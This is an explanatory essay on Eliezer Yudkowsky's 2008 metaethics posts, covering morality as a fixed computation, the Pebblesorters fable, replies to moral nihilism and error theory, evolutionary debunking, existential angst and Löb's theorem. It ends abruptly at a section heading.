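# Yudkowsky's replies to moral nihilism, from "Could Anything Be Right?" to "No License To Be Human"

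## The 2008 posts and the theory they defend

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. The question of which acts are right belongs to ordinary ethics. In the summer of 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and theorist of artificial intelligence, published a long series of posts on metaethics at Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The discussion site LessWrong now hosts them. Yudkowsky had a practical motive, since he hoped to build a machine that does what is right and thought he needed to know what "right" refers to. But most of the argument is moral philosophy, and readers can follow it without any interest in machines.

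### Morality, metaethics and two ways of doubting

*Changing Your Metaethics* uses an example to distinguish morality from metaethics. "Killing people is wrong" is a moral claim, while "You shouldn't kill people because God prohibited it" is metaethics, because it adds an account of where the wrongness comes from. Yudkowsky imagines a panel of theists, Platonists and Objectivists (followers of Ayn Rand) who all agree that killing is wrong but disagree about what "wrong" means. Each insists that morality has no basis if their own account is false.

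One commenter objected that few people stop at "killing is wrong". They add exceptions for soldiers, police officers, doctors and people defending themselves, and the commenter wondered how anyone could settle those without metaethics. Another replied that the usual reasons for the exceptions are themselves moral: life is valuable, and in these cases refusing to kill would show less regard for it. The reply seems correct, and it explains how people can argue about morality for a lifetime without a metaethical theory. (Yudkowsky originally wrote "metamorality". He switched after a reader told him the coinage suggested that he did not know the academic field existed, so some of the old comments use a word that has vanished from the post.)

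Moral nihilism is the view that nothing is right or wrong. Moral relativism is the view that what is right varies with the person, culture or species that judges. People often confuse the two, but they differ on cases such as an ancient slaveholder who thought slavery acceptable. A nihilist holds that the slaveholder and an abolitionist are both mistaken, because both think slavery has a moral status and it has none. A relativist holds that each may be correct by the standards of his own time. Most people want to say that slavery was wrong then too, whatever anybody thought of it, which is incompatible with both views. Yudkowsky wants to defend this claim without appealing to God or to any moral ingredient in physics.

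Yudkowsky approached his theory gradually. *Could Anything Be Right?*, published on 18 July 2008, addresses someone who doubts all of morality at once. *Existential Angst Factory* followed on 19 July. According to LessWrong's *2008 Articles/Summaries*, it argues that much existential angst comes from people who are unhappy about something else in their lives and are trying to solve the wrong problem. *Changing Your Metaethics*, on 27 July, collects what Yudkowsky calls lines of retreat. These are prepared answers to the question "what would I do if this belief were false?", and they make the belief easier to give up. He published the theory on 29 July as *The Meaning of Right* and spent the next three weeks clarifying it and arguing with readers. *No License To Be Human*, on 20 August, considers whether the theory makes "right" a word for human habits. *Invisible Frameworks* closed the sequence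 on 22 August with a reply to a reader, Roko, who had proposed a more "objective" source of values.

### "Right" as a fixed computation

Yudkowsky begins *The Meaning of Right* by temporarily setting aside the question "what is rightness?" and asking how a brain comes to label things "right", which is a factual question in cognitive science.

His standard case is a child on a railway line with a train approaching and a switch that will stop the train. If flipping the switch is right, then so is pulling a string that flips it, and so is pressing a button that pulls the string. Each act is right because of the outcome it helps bring about. Somebody who keeps asking "why?" goes from the button to the string to the switch to the child, and ends up at "why should the child live?" One can answer that the child might become a great scientist, but this only invites the next "why?" Eventually the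 chain reaches a terminal value, something people want for itself. The button, the string and the switch have instrumental value because people want them as a way to get something else.

A simple planning machine whose only job is to save children can illustrate the mechanism. The machine searches a model of its surroundings from both ends. Working forward from the actions open to it, it marks every situation it can reach. Working backward from situations in which the child lives, it marks every situation that leads there. When the two sets of marks meet, the machine has a plan and carries it out, for example by flipping a switch. The mark "leads-to-child-living" is a bit in the machine's memory. Nothing corresponding to it hangs off the switch "like a tiny little XML tag", as Yudkowsky puts it (XML is a format for attaching labels to pieces of text).

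Yudkowsky uses arithmetic to argue that the mark need not be a fiction, because a property can have definite answers as long as there is a definite way to compute it. Suppose a creature sees every group of objects as having a "remainder-ness", which is the remainder after division by 5. Since 17 = 3 × 5 + 2, a group of 17 stones looks to this creature like a group of 2. The creature may not know how to count, and remainder-ness is not a physical property like electric charge, but "those stones have remainder 2" is still true of 17 stones and false of 18.

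Yudkowsky argues that for human beings, "right" works like the machine's mark, but with a far bigger test behind it. The test asks whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and control their own lives, whether justice was served, and many other questions that nobody has listed. It also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if she heard them, so her present moral opinions only approximate the answer the full test would give. People use the test constantly, but they can no more write it down than print out a list of the neurons in their own brains. "Fixed" is the important word in the title of his follow-up post of 8 August, *Morality as Fixed Computation*.

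What "fixed" means is easiest to see with functions. One could read "right" as a function with two inputs, a judge and an act:

Right(judge, act) = whatever that judge's current standards say about the act.

Or one could read it as a function with a single input:

Right(act) = the answer that one particular test gives about the act.

Yudkowsky means the function with a single input. Suppose somebody slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. On the two-input reading, killing becomes right when the pill takes effect, because the judge has changed. On the single-input reading, the answer stays the same, because the judge is not an input to the function. He might still kill, but something other than morality would be controlling his actions. This is how he explains the common conviction that murder would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

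A good argument that persuades a slaveholder to free his slaves also changes his brain. The theory has to treat the argument as a correction and the pill as a corruption, even though both are just physical causes of new opinions. Yudkowsky answers that the computation also includes the standard for what counts as an argument. That is consistent, but it makes the theory depend heavily on a part that nobody can inspect. He is fairly open about this. He does not think his own values form a consistent system, and he speaks of extrapolating them only "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

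Yudkowsky also uses the theory to answer the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued that any definition of "good" must miss something, because one can still sensibly ask whether the thing so defined is good. If "good" is replaced with what Yudkowsky thinks it stands for, "why is happiness good?" becomes "why does happiness match {happiness + survival + justice + individuality + …}?" He compares this to asking why 4 = 4, as opposed to why 2 + 2 = 4. On his account, the question whether the big computation is right feels open because nobody has the whole list in view. If someone did, the question would become whether A = A.

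This reply works only for someone whose brain computes the same thing as Yudkowsky's. He expects much overlap among "neurologically intact humans" because they share an evolved psychology, and he doubts that many present disputes about values are unresolvable, but he does not promise agreement. If three people find a pie and one of them, a psychopath, insists on having all of it, fairness is still a third each, though there may be no way to get the psychopath to care.

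### Why no argument persuades every mind

The psychopath is a mild example of a point Yudkowsky had defended a month earlier, on 26 June, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. He thinks no argument about anything can convince every mind capable of following it, although many people feel that a truly valid moral argument should.

He offers a counting argument and a construction. The counting argument considers all minds that one could specify in a trillion bits or less. A claim of the form "every such mind accepts argument A" has around two to the trillionth power chances to be false. This is suggestive at best, since a large number of cases does not by itself produce an exception. (There are infinitely many even numbers, and every one of them is divisible by 2.)

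Yudkowsky's construction starts from the premise that a mind is a physical system, so its assent to an argument is a physical event, such as a transistor outputting +3 volts at a certain moment. He then imagines a second mind exactly like the first, except that a little grey man waits under a trapdoor beneath the transistor. At that moment the man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so the second mind hears the same argument and does not assent. The laws of physics allow this, and the argument could still persuade the second mind only if some other force that nobody built in appeared and stopped the grey man. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments, it is a property of minds".

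People resist this, he thinks, because they picture a reasonable ghost inside every mind that can look over the mind's own workings and overrule them. They suppose that if every assumption and habit of inference were removed, the ghost would remain, ready to hear the case from the beginning. This imagined mind with no starting assumptions is the ghost of perfect emptiness, or in Yudkowsky's own phrase, an "ideal philosopher of perfect emptiness". But a mind without even the rule that takes it from "if A then B" and "A" to "B" cannot move from any premise to any conclusion, and is no more able to reason than a rock.

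Factual claims can also fail to persuade every possible mind. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7 that the next ball is red. Yudkowsky points out that another mind could follow the laws of probability just as strictly but start from a different prior belief about the barrel and arrive at 2/7. Few people infer from this that the contents of the barrel are a matter of opinion, and he argues that failing to persuade every possible mind does not make morality arbitrary either.

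A follower of Kant could fairly object that "universal" only meant "binding on all rational minds", and that a mind isn't reasoning if it dissents because the grey man has sabotaged its transistor. The paperclip maximizer, which Yudkowsky brings up in *The Meaning of Right*, answers this objection better than the grey man does. It is an imagined artificial mind that wants only to maximize the number of paperclips in the universe. It could be excellent at logic, prediction and planning, and on his view a moral argument would still not move it. He and the Kantian really disagree about whether such a mind would count as fully rational, and knowing how it is wired would not settle that.

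### The Pebblesorters

In early August Yudkowsky put these ideas into a fable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*. The Pebblesorters are a species whose one passion is gathering pebbles into correct heaps and scattering incorrect ones. They cannot explain what makes a heap correct. They have not noticed, though a reader may, that the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, meaning a number divisible only by 1 and itself.

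Three thousand years ago their Great Leader Biko made a heap of 91 pebbles and proclaimed it correct. It is an easy mistake. The number 91 is odd, it does not end in 5, and its digits add up to 10, so 3 does not divide it. It looks every bit as prime as its neighbours 89 and 97, which are. His followers built many more heaps of 91, some of them great works of art. But 91 = 7 × 13, and anyone can lay the pebbles out in 7 rows of 13 with none left over. In *No License To Be Human* a Pebblesorter makes this very argument, with a row of 13 and a row of 7 set at right angles, and demands to know how anyone can see that and still call the heap correct. Over some centuries the educated came to doubt the heaps of 91, and in the end the Pebblesorters scattered all of them, Biko's original included. Much later two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957, which ended when a philosopher exhibited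 a heap of 19 beside a heap of 103. (19 × 103 = 1957.)

The sceptics in the fable, the Heap Relativists, maintain that opinions about heaps have changed over time without becoming more correct, and that 91 was simply accepted once and later rejected. A reader who knows about primes can see that they are mistaken. Biko was wrong about 91 on the day he built the heap, even though everyone around him agreed with him. He was wrong by the test that his own people were applying without knowing how to state it, and no god or law of physics was needed to make him wrong. Yudkowsky thinks that slaveholders were wrong in the same way.

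The Pebblesorters also illustrate the point about persuasion. They expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to see which heaps are correct, so they feel safe building one at random. A human reader can see that this is foolish, because a very clever machine might know all about prime numbers and have no interest in piling up pebbles.

One commenter, ShardPhoenix, found the analogy "a bit strained", because human morality is presumably much more complicated than a taste for primes. The complaint has some force, since primality has a one-line definition, and arranging a heap into 7 rows of 13 settles the dispute for anyone who cares about primality. Yudkowsky himself says that nobody can state the moral test, so a moral argument seldom settles a dispute that way. The reader also sees the fable from outside, while people arguing about ethics are in the Pebblesorters' position. In a later discussion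 thread, *[SEQ RERUN] Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a participant made the related point that the rule is easy for us to see, while the Pebblesorters have no such confidence.

### What readers feared

This theory alarms people, as Yudkowsky expected. If rightness is the output of a computation that runs in human brains, then physics contains no rightness, and someone who hoped to find it there may decide that nothing is right. Yudkowsky had similar doubts in his youth. He writes that he was ready to obey an external, objective morality as soon as he discovered one, and that in the meantime he questioned even the value of happiness. *Could Anything Be Right?* is his reply to that younger self, and it focuses on how much moral knowledge a person already needs in order to doubt.

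Another fear is that if a person's brain computes what is right, then whatever that person thinks is right must be right. *Changing Your Metaethics* answers with two calculators. The first works out "What is 2 + 3?" If it malfunctions and displays 6, it is wrong. The second works out "What do I output when someone presses '2', '+', and '3'?" Whatever it displays is correct, so its output gives no information about addition. Yudkowsky holds that moral judgment resembles the first calculator and can be wrong, because the brain is computing an answer about the child on the tracks rather than about its own output.

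The most persistent worry, even for readers who accept all of this, is about the Pebblesorters. They have one test and humans have another, so it is no surprise that a human author reserves the word "right" for the human one. Yudkowsky had labelled the Pebblesorters' standard "p-right", and some readers replied that in fairness he should call his own "h-right", for "human-right". He refused in *No License To Be Human*, and several commenters on that post told him that he was a relativist anyway.

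## The answer to moral nihilism and existential angst

In 1999 Yudkowsky thought that something might well be right, though he had no idea what, so he was not quite a moral nihilist. *Could Anything Be Right?* recounts that, for all he knew, morality required the extermination of the human species, and that if it did, he saw no virtue in resisting. He did not trust his moral feelings, because evolution had produced them. But he expected that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, could reason its way to the answer.

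### What a person must know in order to doubt

Yudkowsky now thinks that this position was inconsistent. He begins with an example he credits to the philosopher Donald Davidson. Suppose someone believes that "beavers" live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds as adults. This person has no beliefs about beavers at all, not even false ones, because to be wrong about a thing, one must first be right about it to some extent. (A footnote in the edited text of *Could Anything Be Right?* cites an article on Davidson by Richard Rorty as the source.) Somebody who claims to know nothing about what is right, or about how to find out, is in a similar position. Yudkowsky asks how "I don't know what is right" would then differ from "I don't know what is wakalixes", where "wakalixes" is a nonsense word.

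The beaver principle is too strong. Saul Kripke pointed out in *Naming and Necessity* that the only thing many people believe about Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, is false, because Richard Dedekind discovered them first. Their belief is still about Peano, because they got his name through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. Someone who learned the word "beaver" from a zoologist could likewise be wrong about real beavers. But this does not help the Yudkowsky of 1999 much, because the chain for Peano starts with someone who met him, while Yudkowsky, by his own account, had no information about morality from anyone.

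The superintelligence was supposed to discover what is right, but its builders must first write a program. If they cannot write down what is right, they might write a procedure for discovering it, or a procedure for discovering such a procedure, and so on. At every level they need a reason to expect that this procedure, rather than another, will lead to morality, and someone who knows nothing about morality has no such reason. Yudkowsky quotes Marcello Herreshoff's remark that people run a program only when they don't know its output but do know an important fact about it. A reader correctly objected that people also run programs to get things done, such as printing the numbers from 1 to 100, but someone who runs that program already knows what it will print.

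Yudkowsky supports the point with the no-free-lunch theorems of computer science. In his version, no plan is better on average than any other in a universe of maximum entropy, roughly one with no patterns to exploit. The first commenter replied that Yudkowsky had misstated the theorems, which average over all utility functions (all possible ways of scoring outcomes). The commenter added that a theorem about a universe without patterns would be useless because ours has them.

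The commenter's version is closer to the usual one, and I​t happens to suit Yudkowsky's argument better. Take two acts, A and B, and let a "possible morality" be any way of marking each of them right or wrong. There are four: both are right, only A is, only B is, or neither is. Always doing A is right under two of the four, and so is always doing B. More knowledge of physics will not break the tie, because the uncertainty is about the marks. To break it, one has to give some of the four more weight than others, which already amounts to an opinion about morality. (Equal weights are a choice too, though a person who professes total ignorance can hardly complain about them.)

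Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had made the ignorant thinker too helpless. A "morally empty philosopher" could still study how agents with various goals should make decisions, learn to catch its own mistakes, and consider joy and other evolved impulses as possible clues to something deeper. Most of this seems right, since one can be good at reasoning without knowing any ethics. But a thinker who counts joy but not the weather as a clue to what is right has some idea of what rightness is like.

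The young Yudkowsky distrusted his moral feelings because mere evolution had produced them. Yudkowsky later replies that this distrust is itself a moral feeling. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, cruelty included, and a person who finds it a poor source of morality is judging it by moral standards. Those standards come from his human brain, which also evolved, so if he rejects everything evolution gave him, he also rejects his reason for distrusting it.

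Finally, Yudkowsky asks his younger self to imagine a morality that humans do not perceive and do not want to perceive. No argument for adopting it, or for adopting a procedure that led to it, would appeal to them. He asks what would make this morality "rather than a stone tablet somewhere" inscribed with "Thou shalt murder" and no justification. If nothing would, then the meaning of "right" must depend partly on what people can recognise as right.

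Yudkowsky then sees no reason not to accept also that joy is preferable to sorrow, other things being equal. He wants to treat this as part of the question "what is right?" while allowing that he might later find grounds for criticising it. He compares this to a scientist who changes her idea of evidence after seeing the proofs behind Bayesian probability, the standard mathematical account of how to revise beliefs. She can change her mind only because she was already open to persuasion by proofs of that sort.

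One reader protested that "why not" is never good enough and that he would always ask why. He has a point. The argument about meaning shows that a speaker must know something about his subject, but that can be very little. Doctors could discuss the cause of malaria when all they knew about it was that it produced certain fevers. So the case for joy over sorrow has to rest instead on the fact that people can only start from what they already find credible and revise it bit by bit. Another reader compared this to repairing a ship while it is sailing, when any plank may turn out to be rotten but the crew cannot replace them all at once. The image goes back to the philosopher Otto Neurath.

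### Error theory

Unlike the person addressed so far, who says he knows nothing about morality, a nihilist can say that he knows exactly what "right" means and that nothing has that property. J. L. Mackie defended this view, known as error theory, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), which one commenter complained that Yudkowsky had ignored. According to Mackie, someone who calls an act wrong means that it has an objective feature that gives everyone a reason not to do it, whatever they happen to want. He argued that no such features exist, because they would be unlike anything else in the universe and people would need a special faculty to detect them. He also thought that differences between moral codes were easier to explain by different ways of life than by better and worse perception of objective values. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*,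 compare moral properties on this kind of view to the property of being the Loch Ness Monster.

Witches are a better comparison for testing Yudkowsky's argument. Many people in seventeenth-century Europe believed that a witch was someone who had made a pact with the Devil and could do harm by magic. They had procedures for identifying witches, and they argued about doubtful cases. Unlike users of "wakalixes", users of "witch" had a starting point and some idea of what would count as evidence, but there were no witches. If "right" is a word of this kind, *Could Anything Be Right?* can be correct about the need for a starting point even though nothing is right. The argument refutes Yudkowsky's 1999 position but not Mackie's.

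A commenter called poke held a view similar to Mackie's. Poke thought that "You should open the door before walking through it" is harmless, because it is only a warning about what will happen otherwise, but that most people who say you shouldn't murder your rival superstitiously expect some sort of karmic retribution for murder.

To answer error theorists such as Mackie, Yudkowsky needs his positive theory, on which "right" refers to a fixed computation and does not have authority over every possible mind. They then disagree about which parts of the ordinary idea of "right" are essential to it. When physicists found that tables are mostly empty space, people kept calling tables solid, because they had mainly cared that cups don't fall through. When educated Europeans stopped believing in black magic, they concluded that there had never been any witches. Mackie thinks universal authority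 is essential to "right", as magic was to "witch", while Yudkowsky thinks we can keep the word without it, as people kept "solid".

This is partly a question about what people mean, which psychologists have studied. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, note that philosophers, including Mackie, generally assumed that ordinary people regard morality as objective. Later experiments suggest that people treat some moral questions as objective and others as relative. In one study by Pölzler and Wright, 87% of responses to abstract questions and 92% of responses to concrete ones went against objectivism. If so, Mackie may have attributed to ordinary speakers a claim that many of them do not make. But Pölzler and Wright also suspect that many studies failed to measure views about objectivity. Their result is also awkward for Yudkowsky, who wants to preserve the conviction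 that murder would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

A reader named Kip Werking objected instead that the stone tablet is troubling because its command is arbitrary, and that showing people know something about morality does not make morality any less arbitrary. People discover what is on the tablet and in their DNA, but they choose neither. Another commenter replied that our genetic dispositions have a claim on us that a tablet lacks, because "I can't abjure my own operating system". This does not answer the objection, because an inescapable disposition can still be bad. Yudkowsky could add that the tablet comes with no justification, while human intuitions respond to reasons. But the standard for what counts as a reason is also a human one, so Werking could ask the same question about that standard.

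### The debate over evolutionary debunking

Academic philosophers were also debating evolution and moral knowledge at the time. Sharon Street's "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) challenges realists, who hold that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, and Street asks how that influence is related to these truths. If it is unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for selection to have left people with mostly true values. A realist might say that ancestors who could perceive moral truths left more descendants. A simpler explanation is that parents who valued their children's survival left more descendants, whether or not their values were true. Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things. Yudkowsky can avoid the dilemma in a similar way, because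 his theory does not include a moral truth outside the human test that evolution might have missed.

Katia Vavova defends the realist with an argument much like Yudkowsky's. In "Debunking Evolutionary Debunking" (2014) she points out that nobody can tell whether evolution led people away from the moral truth without some idea of what that truth is. If the debunker sets aside every moral belief, she has nothing left to compare the evolved ones with. If she keeps some, people can use those to check the rest, and the rest may pass, since survival and the care of children, which evolution led people to value, do seem to be good.

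Vavova's argument is about evidence, while Yudkowsky's is about meaning, so people who reject his theory of "right" can still use hers. But debunkers may reply that they assume our moral beliefs only to show that those beliefs undermine themselves. And even if we have no reason to think our values are mistaken, we may still lack a reason to think they are correct.

One commenter on *Changing Your Metaethics* put the debunking worry more bluntly. This reader thought that morality really computes what people should feel moral about to maximise their genetic fitness in the ancestral environment, and did not care about genetic fitness. Yudkowsky had tried to forestall this objection in the post. He argued that evolution explains why parents love their children, but that parents do not love them for the sake of fitness, and most have never heard of it. He says that judging love by the process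 that produced it is the genetic fallacy.

### Dragging the child off the tracks

Even if these replies work, people may be afraid to give up their old account of morality, so *Changing Your Metaethics* offers them lines of retreat. To someone who thinks that murder is wrong because God forbids it, Yudkowsky would say that obeying God was always the believer's own decision, and that the believer could be moral without the command. He would not begin by attacking the existence of God. The same reply works for other supposed sources of morality. Someone whose theory no longer supports saving the child can "just drag the kid off the train tracks anyway", and someone whose theory recommends killing people can ignore it.

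Yudkowsky suggests that a person's morality may be whatever they would do even if there were no morality. This can't be literally true, because people often do worse than they think they should. A man who would be too cowardly to pull a child off the train tracks may still believe, correctly, that he should. The suggestion works better as reassurance, because people can notice that they care about the child directly and would keep caring while they changed their minds about metaethics. An error theorist can accept all of this, and would also pull the child off the tracks, but would deny that doing so was right.

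A commenter addressed as behemoth accepted that an individual could drop a justification and keep the morality, but doubted that a society could. The commenter asked why children should listen to parents who have rejected any basis for what they teach, and suggested that religion might first have to instil the morality before people can safely discard the religion. This is a good objection to the train-track test, since anyone who takes the test has already had a moral upbringing. Another commenter agreed that children need some vessel for morality, but thought that people bind the two together and so can't move the morality to another vessel when the first one fails.

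Young and Durwin (2012), in *Moral realism as moral motivation*, tested whether belief in objective morality affects charitable giving. Durwin stood near subway stations in the Boston area, wearing the vest of a charity for poor children, and asked 138 people for donations. He first asked some of them whether they agreed that some things are just morally right or wrong, wherever one happens to be from. He asked others whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that moral questions have no absolute right answers. He asked the rest neither question. People who heard the first question were twice as likely to donate as those in either of the other groups, which did not differ from each other. Durwin knew the hypothesis, but he and Young report the same basic pattern with canvassers who did not.

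In a second experiment, Young and Durwin asked people online how much of $20 they would consider giving to a charity of their choice. The averages across 191 participants were:

| Question asked first | Average hypothetical donation |
| --- | --- |
| Are some things just morally right or wrong? | $9.86 |
| Is it up to each person to discover their own moral truths? | $7.32 |
| Are online studies beneficial? | $6.17 |

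The difference between the last two could easily be chance (p = 0.32), and nobody actually gave any money.

These results support behemoth's case less than they first appear to. In both experiments, people who heard the antirealist question were about as generous as those who heard no question about morality. Almost everyone agreed with whichever question they got, so the questions probably drew attention to an idea without changing many convictions. Yudkowsky could agree with the realist question himself, since he thinks some things are just wrong. The experiments did not test people who keep that belief but give up a religious explanation of it.

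There is also reason to doubt the effect. Young and Durwin cite as a precedent a 2008 study in which people cheated less after listing the Ten Commandments. Nineteen laboratories failed to reproduce that result with 4,674 participants, as Medical Xpress' *No evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating behavior, replication effort concludes* (2018) reports. That experiment was different from Young and Durwin's, but it relied on the same idea that a brief reminder can change moral conduct. Pölzler and Wright say that it is "less clear" whether studies that try to shift people's metaethical intuitions replicate. There is better support for the finding that people who see morality as objective tend to be less tolerant of those who disagree with them. Asking people a question outside a subway station is also a poor way to test behemoth's worry about children, which would require following families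 for decades.

### Angst with an ordinary cause

*Existential Angst Factory* discusses people who say they suffer because the universe is a mere dance of atoms. Yudkowsky suspects that most of them are wrong about the cause. Someone in an unsatisfying relationship might go skiing, eat chocolate and volunteer for a charity, and still be unhappy after each. He has stopped hoping that the relationship can improve, so he no longer considers it as an explanation. He sees only that nothing makes him happy, and he concludes that everything is meaningless. Poverty can have the same effect, and so can wealth, as when an heiress has solved the one problem she knew how to solve and is still miserable.

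Yudkowsky advises trying to picture a specific state of affairs in which the angst seems as if it should go away, since this might reveal the real problem. But if someone has a loving relationship, enough money, good health and exciting work that benefits the world, and has signed up for cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope of later revival), and is still unhappy about the meaningless atoms, he grants that "we may have a legitimate problem here".

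Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had left out depression. The commenter poke described uninterrupted despair from the age of 11 until the early twenties, unconnected to outside circumstances. Lara Foster wrote that events and existential worries had helped to set off her depression, but that it then became almost entirely physical. She hardly slept for five months, lost 20 pounds, and was sure she was failing physics when her mark was 99.6. One drug did nothing for her, but she was out jogging within two weeks of starting another. Yudkowsky added a correction to the post, accepting that "random acts of brain chemistry" can cause depression in someone whose life is otherwise fine, and pointing out that a person who mistakes this for a philosophical problem may never try medication.

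The correction improves the advice, but the post still has no data on how often angst has an ordinary cause, and some readers did not recognise themselves in the diagnosis. One said he met all of Yudkowsky's conditions except cryonics and was still waiting for an argument. Another felt sudden meaninglessness at some of the best moments, such as while watching a sunrise or hearing the climax of a piece of music. Even if the diagnosis were right about everybody, it would not refute nihilism, because unhappiness might lead someone to a true belief. Yudkowsky himself warns against judging a thing by its origins.

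A later exchange under the post shows how hard it is to separate the mood from the belief. Jack, a commenter, had once thought his nihilism was a considered philosophical view. After several swings between happiness and unhappiness, he noticed that the nihilism came and went with the unhappiness. Another commenter feared that life would lose its purpose without objective values, and compared this to worrying that a room will go dark if someone closes the curtains. In terms of this comparison, Jack was claiming that the light had come from a table lamp all along. This made the other commenter very sad. Suspecting low blood sugar, they went to have lunch, and afterward the sadness was completely gone. But they still thought that someone who believes meaning depends on objective values, and then decides there are none, still has a reason to be unhappy after eating.

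## Doing what is right and doing what humans want

*No License To Be Human* denies that doing right just means doing what humans want, even if "right" refers to a test that human brains carry out. In the previous post, *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, Yudkowsky admits that however he put it, he could not convey the difference between "do the right thing", "do the human thing" and "do my own thing". He suspected that he saw the difference easily because he had practised mathematical logic, so he explained some logic first.

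### Three calculators and three systems of arithmetic

The first calculator works out 2 + 3, and the second works out its own output. *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* adds a third, which works out what the first one displays, perhaps by tracing the current through the first one's transistors. The third calculator also displays 5, so there is nothing wrong with calculating about calculators. The second is flawed because it calculates only about itself.

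Three systems of arithmetic correspond to the three calculators. Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, together with the ordinary rules of logic. Because we can code formulas and proofs as numbers, a sentence of PA can be about proofs, including proofs in PA. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Nobody has found a false theorem of PA, so it seems harmless to add the claim that PA is sound. PA+1, the counterpart of the third calculator, does this by adding every sentence of the form □P → P ("if PA proves P, then P"), where □P means "PA proves P".

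If PA is sound, the new axioms are all true, so PA+1 is sound too. It is also stronger than PA. One of the new axioms is "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 ≠ 1, it follows that PA does not prove 0 = 1, so PA is consistent. PA cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent.

Self-PA, the counterpart of the second calculator, differs only in that □P in its extra axioms means "Self-PA proves P". This small change ruins it because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If PA or a system that extends it proves "if P is provable in this system, then P", it also proves P.

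To see why, let □ mean "provable in this system", and suppose the system proves □P → P. Gödel's method for constructing self-referring sentences yields a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". (An informal relative is "If this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists.") The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then □L → P is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
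2. If L is provable, the system can also prove that it is, since checking a proof is routine arithmetic. So □L is provable.
3. From □L → P and □L, the system can derive P. So if L is provable, P is provable, and one can carry out this reasoning inside the system.
4. We assumed that the system proves □P → P. Together with step 3, this gives □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
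6. Having proved L, it can prove □L, and from □L and □L → P it can prove P.

Yudkowsky had gone through the proof of Löb's theorem two days earlier in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*. Self-PA has the axiom "if Self-PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1. Everything follows from a contradiction, so Self-PA proves every sentence in its language.

A closely related result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. As the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains, it implies that if PA is consistent, PA cannot prove its own consistency. Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, reviews 25 years of work on "boundary-case exceptions", weaker systems that can include a statement of their own consistency and remain consistent. These systems lack something that PA has, such as a proof that any two numbers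 have a product.

Yudkowsky concludes that people should trust a thought because it follows rules that deserve trust, and never just because they think it. The mathematics supports this only loosely. Both the second calculator and Self-PA are useless for finding out about arithmetic, but the calculator is never wrong, while Self-PA proves every falsehood. People are also not formal systems, and saying "my reasoning is fairly reliable" does not give someone a proof that 0 = 1. Yudkowsky accepts this. He uses induction to argue that induction works, has not been able to show that doing so is inconsistent, and suspects that it is valid.

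Löb's theorem gives a clear case in which relying on one particular set of rules differs from relying on whatever rules one happens to have, even though the two can look identical to someone using those rules. The theorem does not prove anything about morality.

(The theorem later became a research problem in its own right. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post by Yudkowsky from 2013, concerns a machine that writes its own successor and wants a proof that the successor's mathematics is sound. It can get one only if the successor uses weaker mathematics, so each generation would trust less than the last. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* credits Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff with formalising the problem. A commenter on LessWrong's *Löb's Theorem* page recalls it as a major focus at Yudkowsky's institute from about 2011 to 2016, and says it mattered much less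 after the invention of the Garrabrant inductor, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.)

### Coherent and wrong

Yudkowsky first applies the lesson to beliefs about the world. A mind is reflectively coherent when it examines its own ways of judging and endorses them. If five people explore a city and each draws a street map, the maps will roughly agree because they all show the same city. But someone could sit at home with the blinds closed, make up a map and copy it four times. Those five maps would agree perfectly but be useless for getting around the city.

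His example of a mind like this is the Anti-Inductor, who thinks heads less likely each time a coin comes up heads. Asked why they keep reasoning this way when it always fails, the Anti-Inductors answer, "But it's never worked before!" One can put numbers on this by reversing Laplace's rule of succession. After ten sunrises in ten days, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 11/12 that the sun will rise tomorrow. An Anti-Inductor who counts the days without a sunrise instead gets (0 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 1/12. Suppose he has predicted darkness all ten times and always been wrong. When he applies his rule to its own record, he gets a probability of 11/12 that it will work tomorrow, the same as his probability of darkness. His views are consistent, and more reflection will only make him more confident in them.

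Humans also use their habits of reasoning to judge those same habits. Yudkowsky thinks this works for them because they started out roughly right. For example, they had a crude instinct for simplicity, and could use it to discover that Maxwell's equations are a simpler explanation of lightning than Thor. A mind that was wrong about everything would have no sound habits to correct itself with. He calls the human starting point an "epistemic gift", and says "they're wrong, I'm right" about the Anti-Inductors, who would claim the same gift for themselves.

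Yudkowsky knows this sounds dogmatic. But the alternative is to say that any rule becomes trustworthy once its user approves of it, and nobody believes that about the Anti-Inductors' rule. He trusts induction specifically, and he hopes this makes him like PA+1, which has an axiom that a particular system is sound, rather than like Self-PA.

### Why he refuses to say "h-right"

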